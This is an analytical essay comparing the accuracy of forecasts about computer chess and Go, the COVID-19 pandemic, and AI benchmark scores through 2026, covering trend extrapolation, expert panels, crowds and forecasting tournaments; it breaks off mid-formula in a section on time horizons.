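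Faster hardware also makes progress in chess harder to measure, though less so than in Go. The largest jump that AI Impacts found equaled four years of normal progress. It came in 2008, when the Swedish group that rates chess programs introduced a faster computer just as a much stronger program appeared. The average program gained about 120 rating points at the time, which gives a rough idea of how much of the jump was due to the computer. Go has no similar record of old programs on new hardware, so nobody can say how far AlphaGo was from a trend adjusted for computing power.

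AlphaGo broke the recent trend in playing strength, since programs had hardly reduced their handicap against professionals between 2012 and 2014. The public had some warning in December 2014, when two research groups published neural networks that predicted strong players' moves. One of the networks beat a traditional program in 97% of games without searching ahead. Coulom had given his forecast nine months before these networks were published.

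### What players thought machines lacked

In January 1988, Kasparov was asked whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000, and he said "No way." Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen ten months later. In 1989 Kasparov said that no machine would ever beat him, because programs would never match human intuition and imagination. By 1990 he had accepted that a machine as fast as the one IBM planned might defeat most grandmasters, but not himself or his rival Anatoly Karpov.

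Kasparov and Hyatt were mostly right about what the programs lacked. Deep Blue probably had no better intuition about pawns than Hyatt feared, but it searched so deeply that it often didn't need any. Daniel Litt made a similar mistake about mathematics. Forecasters can use a list of missing skills to predict when a machine will succeed only if they know that it needs those skills and how fast it is gaining them. Players had little reason to know either.

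Lee Sedol had less excuse for misjudging AlphaGo, because he could study its games against Fan Hui. He expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. He may have assessed those games fairly, since Fan was a much weaker professional, but AlphaGo had kept improving in the five months between them and Lee's match.

Programmers, by contrast, tended to predict ten years. For chess, Simon and Newell did so in 1957 (it took 40 years), and McCarthy did so in 1968 (21 years) and again in 1989 (eight years). For Go, Deep Blue's chief engineer Feng-hsiung Hsu made the same forecast in 2007 (nine years), as did Coulom in 2014 (two years). Only McCarthy's second forecast and Hsu's were accurate, and both relied on the expected growth of computing power. McCarthy correctly thought that known techniques on faster, probably specialised, hardware would be enough for chess. Hsu expected the same approach to work for Go. He was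 right about the date, but AlphaGo won with neural networks, which he had not counted on.

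## Who forecast the COVID-19 pandemic best?

COVID-19 forecasters could be judged on thousands of outcomes, rather than the one match available in chess and Go, because health agencies published new counts every day and dozens of teams forecast them in public. Unlike in board games, people who hear a forecast about an epidemic may act on it and change the result.

### January to March 2020

On January 14, 2020, the World Health Organization tweeted that Chinese investigators had found no clear evidence that the new virus spread between people. It declared an international emergency on January 30 and called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11. Nancy Messonnier of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) gave Americans a clear warning on February 25, when she said that the virus would spread within the country and that the question was when.

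Some academic modellers were well ahead of the agencies. In a *Lancet* paper of January 31, Joseph Wu, Kathy Leung and Gabriel Leung of the University of Hong Kong estimated that about 76,000 people in Wuhan had caught the virus by January 25. The official count for all of China was then about 2,000. They also calculated that infections were doubling every 6.4 days.

Outsiders who extrapolated a trend could reach opposite conclusions, depending on which trend they chose. Tomas Pueyo, a technology executive, wrote on March 10 that cases were growing exponentially and that the virus would overwhelm hospitals within days, or perhaps a week or two. New York's hospitals were in crisis by the end of the month. On March 19, as China reported a day without new local cases, Elon Musk tweeted that "based on current trends" the US would probably have close to zero new cases by the end of April. The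 US was reporting roughly 30,000 new cases a day by then. People remember both forecasts because of how they turned out, so these examples are poor evidence about outsiders in general.

### How far ahead is a doubling time useful?

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, provide a better test. They surveyed 41 professional modellers of infectious disease over 13 weekly rounds from February to May 2020. In the first four rounds, the panel's median forecast of confirmed US cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low.

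In the fifth round, on March 16 and 17, a simple extrapolation would probably have beaten the panel. Johns Hopkins University had counted about 500 US cases on March 8 and 3,500 on March 15. A sevenfold rise in a week means a doubling time of:

$$\frac{7}{\log_2 7}\approx 2.5\text{ days}$$

The table extends that growth and compares it with the experts' pooled ranges from *How well did experts and laypeople forecast* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021).

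| Date in 2020 | Extrapolated cases | Experts' 80% range | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 22 | 24,500 | 7,061–24,180 | 33,404 |
| March 29 | 171,500 | 10,500–81,500 | 139,061 |
| April 16 | 26 million | Not asked | About 650,000 |

The extrapolation was 27% too low after one week and 23% too high after two. After a month it was 39 times too high, and by late April it would have predicted more cases than there were people in the US.

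Small errors in the growth rate compound in the same way. If the true doubling time had been three days, the one-week forecast would have been about 40% too high and the six-week forecast about seven times too high. The two-week forecast also succeeded partly by luck, because laboratories were testing many more people each day, so confirmed cases rose faster than infections.

The expert panel's judgement was far more useful than the doubling time for forecasting deaths by the end of the year. In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died, the panel gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths in 2020 and nearly even odds of more than 250,000. The CDC eventually counted 379,705.

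### Curve fitting and transmission models

A forecaster who wants to look further ahead than a few weeks needs some account of how the growth will end. One approach is to fit a curve that rises and falls, using places where the epidemic has already passed its peak. The other is to model transmission. Most epidemiologists use *SEIR models*, which move people through four groups: susceptible, exposed (infected but not yet infectious), infectious, and recovered or dead. The central equation is:

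$$\text{new infections per day}=\beta\,I\,\frac{S}{N}$$

Here $I$ is the number of infectious people, $S/N$ is the share of the population still susceptible, and $\beta$ is how many people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. Multiplying $\beta\,S/N$ by the number of days a person stays infectious gives $R$, the average number of people each case infects. Infections grow when $R$ is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1.

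Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so the equation predicts the same exponential growth as extrapolating from the doubling time. The forecasts diverge later, as people become immune or reduce their contacts. Suppose $R$ starts at 2.5 and each round of infection takes five days. If people halve their contacts, $R$ falls to 1.25 and daily infections are nine times higher after 50 days. If they cut contacts by 70%, $R$ falls to 0.75 and daily infections drop by about 94% over the same period. The two outcomes differ by a factor of about 165, and in March 2020 nobody knew how far Americans would cut their contacts.

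Many early SEIR models did not account for people changing their behaviour, so they projected millions of deaths. According to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, this was one reason the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, fit curves to death counts instead. Death counts from Wuhan already included the effects of a lockdown, so IHME's researchers didn't have to guess how people would respond to one, but they had to assume that Americans would respond much as people in Wuhan had.

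### IHME's first model

IHME released its model on March 26, and the White House used it in planning. KQED's *Coronavirus Model Used by Trump Administration to Guide Reopening Is Flawed* explains that the researchers fitted a bell curve to daily deaths in Wuhan, and later in 19 cities in Italy and Spain. They then worked out how far along that curve each US state was. A bell curve falls as fast as it rises and never rises again, so the method could not produce a slow decline or a second wave.

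In late March IHME projected 81,114 US deaths over the next four months, with a 95% range of 38,242 to 162,106. It lowered the figure to about 60,000 in early April and raised it to 68,000 a week later. The true total on August 4 was about 157,000, just inside the original range.

IHME's short-range forecasts had much less reliable ranges. The statistician Sally Cripps and colleagues found that the next day's death count fell outside the 95% range 70% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Forecasts of intensive-care beds in New York began to match the real numbers only in early May, after the wave had started to recede, according to *A Case Study in Model Failure?* (2020).

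Epidemiologists objected mainly to IHME's method. Marc Lipsitch of Harvard told reporters that most people in his field did not think it suited the problem, because it left out how infected people pass the virus to susceptible ones. Britta Jewell of Imperial College London and her colleagues argued that distancing rules would probably not work equally well everywhere, and US rules were looser than Wuhan's. Theo Vos of IHME replied that the changes in the institute's projections were well within the stated ranges, which was a fair defence of the totals but not of the daily forecasts.

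On May 4 IHME (2020) raised its projection to nearly 135,000 deaths by August, citing rising travel and eased restrictions. Reopening cannot have been the main reason for the increase. The previous projection was 72,433, and more than 68,000 people had already died, according to GeekWire's *COVID-19 death projection*. At the following week's death rate, the country would have passed 72,433 in two or three days whatever the states did. IHME had made a larger change by combining its curve with a transmission model, as its critics had urged. *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic* describes how IHME changed the method again after May 26, replacing the bell curve with a more flexible one.

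### An outsider with an epidemiologist's model

Youyang Gu, a data scientist with degrees from MIT and no background in epidemiology, began publishing forecasts in early April 2020, partly out of concern about IHME's model. Gu wrote a simple SEIR simulator and took some of its inputs, such as a five-day incubation period, from published research. A machine-learning program set the others, including the share of infected people who die, the date when people began to keep their distance, and $R$, by trying many combinations and keeping those that best reproduced the daily deaths in each place. A full set of forecasts took less than half an hour on a laptop.

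Gu's website compares the two models' forecasts of April 15 for total deaths by August. The last column gives the approximate outcome.

| | IHME | Gu | Deaths by April 21 | Deaths by early August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 21,130 | 40,216 | 24,648 | 35,000 |
| Spain | 18,713 | 31,854 | 21,282 | 28,500 |
| France | 17,448 | 41,643 | 20,829 | 30,000 |

Italy, Spain and France all passed the death totals IHME had forecast for August within six days. Gu's forecasts were too high, but they were much closer than IHME's for Italy and Spain and slightly closer for France. Gu also calculated that, from June 1, simply assuming daily deaths would stay flat for four weeks would have been more accurate than IHME's forecasts.

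Those comparisons come from a rival, who chose the dates. Independent checks are more favorable to IHME. *A Case Study in Model Failure?* compared both models and two others on daily deaths in New York up to June 5, and none stood out. Only 10.2% of all the predictions were within 10% of the reported number, but that is a strict standard for daily figures because states reported far fewer deaths on Sundays and Mondays. *Validation framework for epidemiological models with application to COVID-19 models* rates Gu's model the best of four at predicting the date of the peak in deaths. Three to six weeks ahead, it was usually within about 15 days. The four models had more similar errors in predicting the height of the peak, at around 50%.

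IHME's director, Christopher Murray, accepted that Gu's model worked well for short-term forecasts, according to il manifesto. IHME had some success over longer periods. In June it forecast a second wave starting in mid-September, partly because pneumonia is seasonal. Gu objected that pneumonia deaths are lowest in August and September. IHME was right to expect a large wave, but it came in November, about two months later than forecast. Gu later added an autumn rise to the model but in October 2020 stopped forecasting deaths, so Gu's record does not include the deadliest winter.

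Gu came from outside public health but used the epidemiologists' standard model, while IHME's staff worked in public health and extended a curve. Gu's good results, often described as an outsider beating the experts, are therefore evidence for the practitioners' method as well as for Gu's skill in fitting it to data.

### Twenty-eight models and a flat line

From April 2020, the CDC and the University of Massachusetts Amherst collected many teams' forecasts in the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 28 models on weekly deaths in the 50 states, one to four weeks ahead, over 79 weeks ending in October 2021. The models included a baseline that repeated the latest week's deaths, with a range based on past weekly changes, and an *ensemble* that combined all eligible forecasts into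 one.

The score penalises a forecast for wide ranges and for missing the outcome. Cramer and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of the questions and divided each model's score by the baseline's, so a result below 1 beats the baseline's flat line. Eighteen of the 28 models beat it, led by the ensemble.

| Model | Who made it | Error relative to the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | The Forecast Hub | 0.61 |
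| MechBayes | University of Massachusetts researchers | 0.63 |
| pypm | Dean Karlen, a physicist | 0.64 |
| CovidComplete | Steve McConnell, a software consultant | 0.74 |
| IHME's transmission model | Health statisticians | 0.79 |
| CovidSP | Johns Hopkins epidemiologists | 0.99 |
| Baseline | The Forecast Hub | 1.00 |
| ESG | Robert Walraven, unaffiliated | 1.13 |
| epiforecasts | London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine | 3.17 |

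A forecaster's profession was a poor predictor of their accuracy. Some of the best individual models were transmission models, and others were mostly statistical. The comparison may overstate how well outsiders did as a group, because it covered only teams that submitted regularly for a long time, and those with poor results had less reason to continue.

IHME's new model beat the baseline comfortably, but its ranges were still too narrow. Its 95% ranges contained the outcome 59% of the time.

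### Experts, the public and crowds

In April 2020 Recchia and colleagues asked 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public to forecast the course of the pandemic up to the end of the year. The table gives their median answers, with a separate column for the quarter of the public who scored highest on a numeracy test.

| | Experts | Numerate public | Whole public | Best later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
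| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |

The experts' medians were closer on all four questions, but their lead was small on deaths, the only outcome officials could count directly. The UK passed 30,000 deaths in early May, less than a month after the survey. The experts may have done well on the fatality rates simply because they had read the early estimates.

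Every group was overconfident. Each participant gave four ranges, each of which they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer, so about three should have contained it. The average number that did was 1.8 for the experts, 0.7 for the numerate public and 0.5 for the whole public. But few of the experts, recruited through social media, specialised in epidemics. Only 19 were epidemiologists, while 65 were statisticians.

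Experienced generalists came closer to matching the experts. In early May 2020, the US expert panel's median forecast for American deaths that year was 256,000, and the median among Metaculus forecasters was 197,000. The experts' median was closer to the CDC's count of 379,705, but that count was also within Metaculus's 80% range, which ended at 460,000, while the experts' range went up to 1.2 million. Recchia and colleagues cite another comparison in which Metaculus forecasters did better than infectious disease modellers on several questions.

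In *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022), a crowd's average forecast two weeks ahead had 11% less error than an ensemble of other teams' models on cases, but 26% more on deaths. The crowd consisted of 32 volunteers, about half of them self-described experts, who made weekly forecasts between October 2020 and March 2021.

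Deaths follow cases by a few weeks, and a model can calculate that relationship better than a person can guess it. Forecasting cases depends more on recent news. In November 2020 Germany introduced a partial lockdown and changed its testing rules. Neither the crowd nor the models foresaw that cases would stop rising, but the crowd adjusted fastest. The crowd was also badly overconfident, with 90% ranges that contained only 55% of case counts two weeks ahead.

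The study was small, with a median of six forecasters per question, and the only two people who took part every week were among its authors. But a British study found the same pattern. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (2025), which summarizes this research, adds that the results held when the researchers counted only self-declared experts.

### What decided accuracy

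Forecasts were less accurate further ahead. In the Forecast Hub, errors were about 76% larger at four weeks than at one. Two teams forecast 20 weeks ahead for every state, and their errors at that range were roughly three to four times their one-week errors, mostly because they underestimated how far deaths might rise. Yet 19 models had a lower average error than the flat-line baseline at four weeks, compared with 11 at one week. Next week usually resembles this week, so a model can add little to the baseline until conditions have had time to change.

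Turning points were hard to predict at any forecast horizon. Forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while they were falling. Even the ensemble's 95% ranges contained fewer than 80% of outcomes during some waves, such as those in Florida and North Dakota.

Many of those turns came from changes in behaviour, which forecasts can cause. On March 16, 2020, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 2.2 million Americans would die if nobody did anything to slow the virus. The report helped persuade governments to act, so the lower death toll doesn't show whether the estimate was right. The epidemiologist Ruth Etzioni worried that IHME's falling projections could cause a similar confusion by making distancing look more effective than the evidence supported, according to KQED.

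One solution is to make a separate forecast for each policy. In May 2020 the US panel expected Texas to have about 1,360 new cases a day by mid-June if it kept reopening and 825 if it didn't. Texas kept reopening, and the first forecast was 23% too low. A government deciding whether to impose a lockdown needs this kind of forecast. Bosse and colleagues point out that if forecasters already expect the lockdown and predict few deaths, their figure doesn't show whether the lockdown is necessary.

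Bad data limited every forecaster. In March and April 2020 the US panel thought that officials were detecting 6% to 16% of infections, while some later estimates for that spring were as low as 0.1%. Death counts were the most reliable data, but what they included changed. In mid-April New York City added nearly 5,000 probable deaths to its count, then stopped reporting probable deaths. Gu's forecasts for New York were too low before the change and too high after it. Extra data did not reliably improve forecasts, since three of the seven best individual models used only cases, hospital admissions and deaths.

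Combining forecasts was the most dependable way to improve them. The Forecast Hub's ensemble was the only model to beat the baseline in every state and territory, although it ranked first for accuracy less often than any other model. Among the US experts, the pooled forecast ranked in the top half on 36 of 44 questions. Giving more weight to experts with better records did not significantly improve the pooled forecast, because experts who did well one week often did badly in another.

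## Who has been most accurate about AI's scores on tests?

AI researchers measure progress with *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks on which they score AI systems. Anyone can check a forecast of a benchmark score for a set date, as with a forecast of COVID-19 deaths. But the record score may not change for a year and then jump when one laboratory publishes a result, so trend modellers often have only a few data points. Many benchmarks also reach *saturation*, when scores approach the maximum and stop measuring progress, before they have a long history.

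### The mathematics benchmark

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of June 30 in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of competition problems that his group had released earlier that year. The best AI system at the time solved 6.9% of them. The forecasters expected 12.7% by mid-2022, and the actual figure was 50.3%.

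The same forecasters expected a little over 50% for 2025, and Steinhardt thought even that was surprisingly high. They also underestimated progress on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from high school to postgraduate level. They predicted 57.1% for mid-2022, and the best system scored about 68%. But they were slightly too optimistic about a benchmark of images altered to fool AI systems.

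The forecasts for MATH missed partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% result, from its Minerva system, on June 30, 2022, the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the best score was about 7%, and the 12.7% forecast would have looked slightly too high. Still, good forecasters should have given some probability to a jump of that kind, and very few did. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good track record and a special interest in AI. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

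In 2021, MATH was only a few months old, so it had too little history for a trend line to help. A forecaster could have looked instead at how fast scores had risen on earlier benchmarks. On LAMBADA, for example, they rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. That comparison would have made 50% on MATH seem possible, although it is easier to pick the right precedent in hindsight.

After Minerva there was a trend to extrapolate, but it would have given forecasts that were too high rather than too low. A straight line through 6.9% in August 2021 and 50.3% in June 2022 reaches about 100% by June 2023, and an S-curve through the same points, capped at 100%, reaches about 95%. The actual score was 69.6%.

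Steinhardt's own forecast for June 2023 was much better. In July 2022 he combined the overall trend with a list of specific ways AI systems might improve, such as larger models and better methods for getting them to reason step by step. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. He later judged that he had identified most of the right causes but had forgotten that bigger models would also train on more data.

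Steinhardt's knowledge of the field was especially useful on MMLU. Hypermind's median forecast for 2023 was 72.5%. He pointed out that just combining two already published methods should give about 74%, so the forecast was probably too low. GPT-4 scored 86.4%.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that in the results up to 2023, Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, and Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress the most. Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd level with or slightly ahead of himself, followed by the AI experts in a separate 2022 tournament, that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind. He was judging his own forecasts, and on only two questions. The tournament had not asked about 2023, so he judged its 2024 forecasts by how plausible they looked in light of the Metaculus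 crowd's forecasts a year later. Metaculus also analysed all its AI questions and found that its forecasts clearly beat naive baselines.

In 2022 Steinhardt thought AI experts were even worse forecasters than Hypermind's, based on what colleagues said in hallway conversations. By 2023 he had formal forecasts from experts, who gave probabilities and were paid small amounts for accuracy, and these forecasts were more accurate than the generalists'. He concluded that experts' formal forecasts deserve more trust than their casual remarks. This is plausible, but the forecasts and the remarks came from different people, and experts who volunteer to make forecasts may already be better at it.

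### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, put experts and superforecasters on the same questions. According to Williams, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. (Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives these two numbers the other way round, but 89 superforecasters completed the opening survey, so Williams must be right.)

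The participants first forecast alone. They then worked in teams, wrote down the best arguments for high and low answers, and revised their forecasts in stages. The organisers paid for accuracy and gave prizes for good explanations. They hoped that each group would learn from the other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much on the main long-range threats in four months.

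Four of the questions settled so far were about AI's performance on tests. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages, and the olympiad is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for the world's best high-school students.

| | Experts | Superforecasters |
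|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, a well-calibrated forecaster's would average about 50% over many questions. By that standard, the experts were moderately too pessimistic about the three benchmarks, and the superforecasters were much too pessimistic. But the four results aren't independent, because the same general improvement in language models contributed to all of them. They are closer to one or two surprises than to four.

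Part of the experts' advantage was that more of them knew about recent results. In the first stage, superforecasters put the 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, barely above the score that Minerva had just reached. Steinhardt's explanation is that they did not know about Minerva, while more of the AI experts did. The superforecasters raised their forecasts by the final stage, but not by enough. At least one AI researcher in the tournament had learned GPT-4's MMLU score months before OpenAI announced it, and skipped the MMLU question for that reason.

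The expert group was also small and unusual. By Hadshar's count, as few as five AI specialists answered some of the tournament's other AI questions. The organisers recruited experts partly through organisations that work on existential risk, whose staff probably followed AI progress more closely than most AI researchers did.

The experts' lead on AI disappeared in the overall results. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers all 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and finds experts and superforecasters about equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups. Experts tended to expect faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, and in climate technology this made them less accurate. Their better results on AI may therefore partly reflect a general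 optimism about technology that happened to suit the AI questions.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. The median did slightly better than the no-change algorithm, but there was no sign that it beat the trend algorithm.

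We can't infer much about AI from this result, because the institute's summary gives the algorithms' performance only for all 38 questions together. Many of those questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not happen, and the algorithms are hard to beat on both. On MATH, predicting no change from Minerva's score would have given a forecast of about 50% for 2024, but the best systems had already passed 84% in 2023. The experts' median forecast of 80% was far better. A straight line through the two scores available in 2022 would have reached 100% about a year too soon. So on MATH, at least, the experts probably beat one of the algorithms easily and were competitive with the other.

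### A wager on the mathematical olympiad

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed publicly about the olympiad gold medal that the tournament's forecasters thought so unlikely. Christiano, an AI researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems with human feedback, expected AI progress to be fairly continuous, so that forecasters could see large changes coming. Yudkowsky thought the future was harder to predict and that extending smooth trends was a poor guide to it.

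Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question they disagreed on that would be resolved before anything drastic happened. In November 2021 they settled on whether an AI would be able to win gold at the IMO in any year from 2022 to 2025. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano put the chance at 8% and took Yudkowsky's estimate to be at least 16%. Christiano also put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those contests at 4%.

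In July 2025 experimental language models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

Christiano had set out beforehand how much this should count. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so that result would earn Yudkowsky one *bit* of credit, the unit for a factor of two. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky had given it 84%. Both men had poor Brier scores, 0.85 for Christiano and 0.71 for Yudkowsky, because both had thought gold was unlikely.

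Christiano's 8% was a practitioner's judgement about a neighbouring field, so it shouldn't count as a defeat for trend forecasting. He wrote at the time that there was almost no trend to extrapolate, and that he was testing an intuition about automated theorem proving, a field he had never worked in. His forecast nearly matched the 8.6% that the tournament's experts gave in 2022, so it probably wasn't unusual among people who thought about AI professionally. Christiano guessed that most academics in AI would side with him, while a commenter on the post thought that most people in deep learning would give a figure above 16%.

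Luck also played a role, because the difficulty of an olympiad depends on which problems the organisers choose. Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, pointed out that the 2015 contest had five problems that a specialised program might solve by known methods. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that in the year AI did win, the five problems it solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder. A slightly different set of problems could have reversed the result of the wager, even with the same AI.

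The sixth problem would normally have counted as the hardest, so Christiano's more specific forecast, the 4%, held up through 2025. It would have failed a year later, because several AI systems achieved perfect scores in July 2026.

The best early forecast may have come from a small prediction market that a reader set up for the wager in 2022. At one point it stood at 58%. A trader who thought this absurdly high then bet it down to 40%, still more than twice Yudkowsky's figure. But the market had few traders and its price was erratic at first, so the price may not have reflected much thought.

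### The survey for 2025

By the end of 2024, surprisingly fast AI progress had caught forecasters out several times. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, asked people to predict AI's scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reports that 421 people responded, mostly recruited through social media and a newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, though usually no more than five years. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

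Many of them were therefore AI practitioners, though far from typical. The group took rapid progress seriously, and its median forecasts for benchmarks were good. The starting scores in the table include the results of o3, a model OpenAI announced on December 20, 2024, while the survey was open.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Starting score | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
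| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored as percentages, the median forecast missed by about 10 percentage points on average, while a forecast of no change would have missed by about 30. Two of the median forecasts were too low, one was too high, and one was almost exactly right, which is a clear improvement on 2022.

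The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks, however, because most forecasters already knew about more than half of the eventual rise when they answered. The best score before o3 was 2%, and according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters made their predictions after o3 was announced.

Respondents' comments help explain the errors on Cybench and SWE-bench. On Cybench, some people relied on a general feeling that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others reasoned that AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because these might attract scrutiny. That reasoning poorly predicted what the companies did, even though it sounds like something an insider would know.

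On SWE-bench, many forecasters argued that scores were on the steep part of an S-curve and would soon approach the ceiling of about 90%. Scores did follow an S-curve, but not at the speed they predicted. Epoch AI found that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, so most of the problems that individual models still failed were within reach, but no single model had solved all of that 87%.

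Cotra, who came third in the survey, made a complete set of predictions a week before o3 appeared. On Planned Obsolescence, the blog where these predictions appear, Cotra reports overestimating progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. Three of the named staff of the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, finished 10th, 16th and 41st. These are all good results, but the project listed only staff who had agreed to share their names. They did worst on questions where they expected more progress than occurred.

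The survey's largest error was on revenue. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Cotra predicted about $17 billion.

Extending the trend would have helped here, but not enough. The survey's starting figure was $4.7 billion, which included an old number for OpenAI. The true figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, but revenue grew almost fivefold. About a fifth of the total error came from bad data, and most of the rest came from growth that was faster than anyone's trend implied. Cotra's forecast for December 2026 is $110 billion, which assumes that the growth of 2025 will roughly repeat.

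Forecasters also did poorly at predicting OpenAI's own assessments of whether its models had become more dangerous. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the company would raise its risk level for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous behaviour, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. These forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The respondents expected scores to rise, but they underestimated how much a model could help someone with basic training make a biological weapon.

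### The forecasts for 2026

At the end of 2025, forecasters on the LEAP panel again underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20. The median expert predicted that the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Almost immediately after the survey closed, the institute noted that GPT-5.2 had already scored 33%.

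However, a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so 14% is about two of them and 33% is five. The four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems in total. GPT-5.2's result was a real advance, but on a test this small, a few lucky solutions could make any forecaster look bad. There was also no useful trend to fit, since the previous best score was a single correct answer.

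The panel's superforecasters disagreed widely, and a quarter of them expected at least 60% by 2030. Readers who defer to the panel's median miss this. Medians in this field have been too low several times, so the higher forecasts may be more useful.

Progress in mathematics exceeded expectations by more. In January 2026 Cotra predicted a score of about 80% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by the end of the year, because gains usually slow as a benchmark approaches saturation. By September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version of the fourth and hardest tier.

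One group of AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving something like a Millennium Prize problem, which was nearly three decades too late. AI apparently solved its first in September 2026, and two months later mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem and probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. Trend modellers could not have plotted progress on the Riemann hypothesis itself, because it would count as unsolved until the day it was proved. The best substitute was to plot AI's results on easier problems, which were all improving quickly by 2025.

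Cotra's January forecasts also included ten tasks, an easier one and a harder one in each of five areas. Cotra gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year, and a 20% chance for each harder one. Planned Obsolescence (2026) scored these forecasts in August, five months early.

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status in August | Harder task (20%) | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
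| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute video | Close | Make a film good enough for a festival | Not done |
| Designing games | Make a simple two-hour story game | Probably done | Make a game as good as admired ones | Not done |
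| Mathematics | Solve the hardest 2026 olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper for a top journal | Arguably done |

Cotra's impression was that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. The stated probabilities imply that AI should complete about five of the ten tasks by the end of December, and it had completed three or four by mid-August. Steady progress through the year would have produced about three by then, so the count alone shows at most a slight lead. The case for a larger lead depends on mathematics, where AI did the harder task at least in spirit. Some people disputed even that, because AI systems could find proofs but were still bad at explaining them in a paper.

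The tasks may also make AI look more capable than it is, because Cotra chose them partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI systems. Even so, some people whose opinions Cotra respected had said in January that the forecasts were probably too optimistic.

### Which trend?

Time horizons offer the best test of whether trend lines beat judgement, because METR's series goes back to 2019 and the time horizon has no obvious ceiling. A simple forecast takes the latest value, $h_0$, and doubles it every $d$ days:

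$$h_t=h_0\times 2^{t/d}$$

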